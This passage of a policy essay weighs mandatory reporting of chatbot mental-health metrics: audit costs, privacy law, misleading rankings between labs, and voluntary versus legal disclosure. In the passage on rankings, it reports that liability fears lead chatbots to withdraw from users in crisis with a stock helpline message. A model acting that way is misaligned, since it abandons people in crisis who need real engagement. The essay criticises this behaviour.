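For the invented service, reading conversations is the largest predictable expense. The company reads those of 100,000 unflagged users twice a year and the auditor does so once, which takes about 5,000 hours in total and costs $750,000 if clinicians are paid $150 an hour. If each of about 110 deaths and serious injuries a year takes 40 hours to investigate, that adds $660,000 at the same rate. Engineers, planted conversations and lawyers might double the total to roughly $3 million a year, or three cents per weekly user. TechNet's complaint that reports and audits are expensive is reasonable for a start-up but unconvincing for a company of this size. A second, looser classifier would cut much of the reading.

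Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that a company that detects suicidal thoughts is inferring something about a user's health. Laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences. A Vermont law lets people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data, so the users who matter most could disappear from the sample. Legislators who require these estimates should say plainly that a company may make them from a random sample, and how long it may keep the data.

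Hanson also argues that companies will struggle to report accurately because models often miss passive remarks, such as wondering about death without having a plan. If companies published recall (the share of actual cases the model detects) next to each count, readers could see how much the count misses.

### False comparisons between companies

Newspapers will rank companies as soon as two of them publish the same row. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that even their summary of labs' policies is not a leaderboard, and numbers are easier to rank than policies. Suppose one lab counts only people who mention a plan or intent to kill themselves and reports 15 users per 10,000. Another also counts people who wish they were dead and reports 45. The two labs may have the same kind of users, and the second may report a higher number only because its definition is wider.

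A shared set of examples would help show whether differences in prevalence come from the labs' definitions of a crisis or from their users. Every lab's clinicians could label the same 500 donated or invented conversations, which would take each lab a few days. If the first lab's clinicians count 100 of them as crises and the second lab's count 300, readers will know that much of the gap comes from the definition. The services would still have different users, so prevalence should never be used to rank their safety. Recall and the live failure rate are fairer to compare, provided that the labs use the same definitions and readers look at the ranges.

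Some counts would harm users if companies competed on them. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that fear of liability already leads some companies to make their chatbots withdraw from people in crisis. A ranking by number of referrals would reward a chatbot that sends a standard helpline message and ends the conversation. This is one reason to publish referral counts only alongside the live failure rate, with a rubric that counts that kind of reply as poor.

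### Voluntary reporting or a legal duty

Voluntary reporting has some advantages. Methods for measuring recall in live use are largely untried, and a law written now could lock in a bad one for years. A lab that chooses to report also has less reason to do only what the wording of a statute requires. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that lawmakers should give developers incentives to improve their mental health support, because rules that drive distressed users away from chatbots may send them to places with less oversight. A reporting law could have that effect if every published failure led to a lawsuit, since the safest response for a lab would be to stop its models from talking to these users.

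The record of voluntary reporting is poor, though. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are the best any lab has published, and Georgetown Law (2025) criticised them for unclear definitions, too little detail about the method and no commitment to regular updates. A company that reports voluntarily can stop when its figures get worse, and its competitors don't have to report at all. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments largely failed to address harm and that a lack of public data delayed any response. Legislators also need the data to judge their own laws. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington's chatbot law, told Mills Rodrigo he wished the big companies were more open so such decisions could be better informed.

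A legal duty to disclose needs someone to enforce it. The AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* asks Congress to let the Federal Trade Commission decide whether developers have been transparent enough and penalise those that haven't. States would find enforcement harder. JCOTS notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and that attorneys general often have too few staff. Large fines don't solve this, because an official still has to notice the violation. SB 796 allowed up to $50,000 per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could have cost up to $1.5 million.

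It is probably best to make part of the schedule compulsory now and the rest later. A law could start by requiring labs to disclose their crisis protocols and their counts of interventions with denominators, report incidents to a regulator, and give access to an auditor they don't choose. Labs already hold most of these records. For the first two years, they would send their estimates of recall and live failures to the regulator in confidence while clinicians and statisticians settled the methods. After that, labs would publish the estimates.

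Penalties should apply to late, false or missing reports, but never to a low figure reported honestly. If a lab could be fined for admitting that its classifier finds only 63% of users with psychosis or mania, it would have a strong incentive not to measure that rate. JCOTS suggests that Virginia review the quality of the data one year after any law takes effect. The reviewers should be able to drop rows as well as add them, because a figure that nobody has used or checked in a year is probably not worth the clinicians' time.
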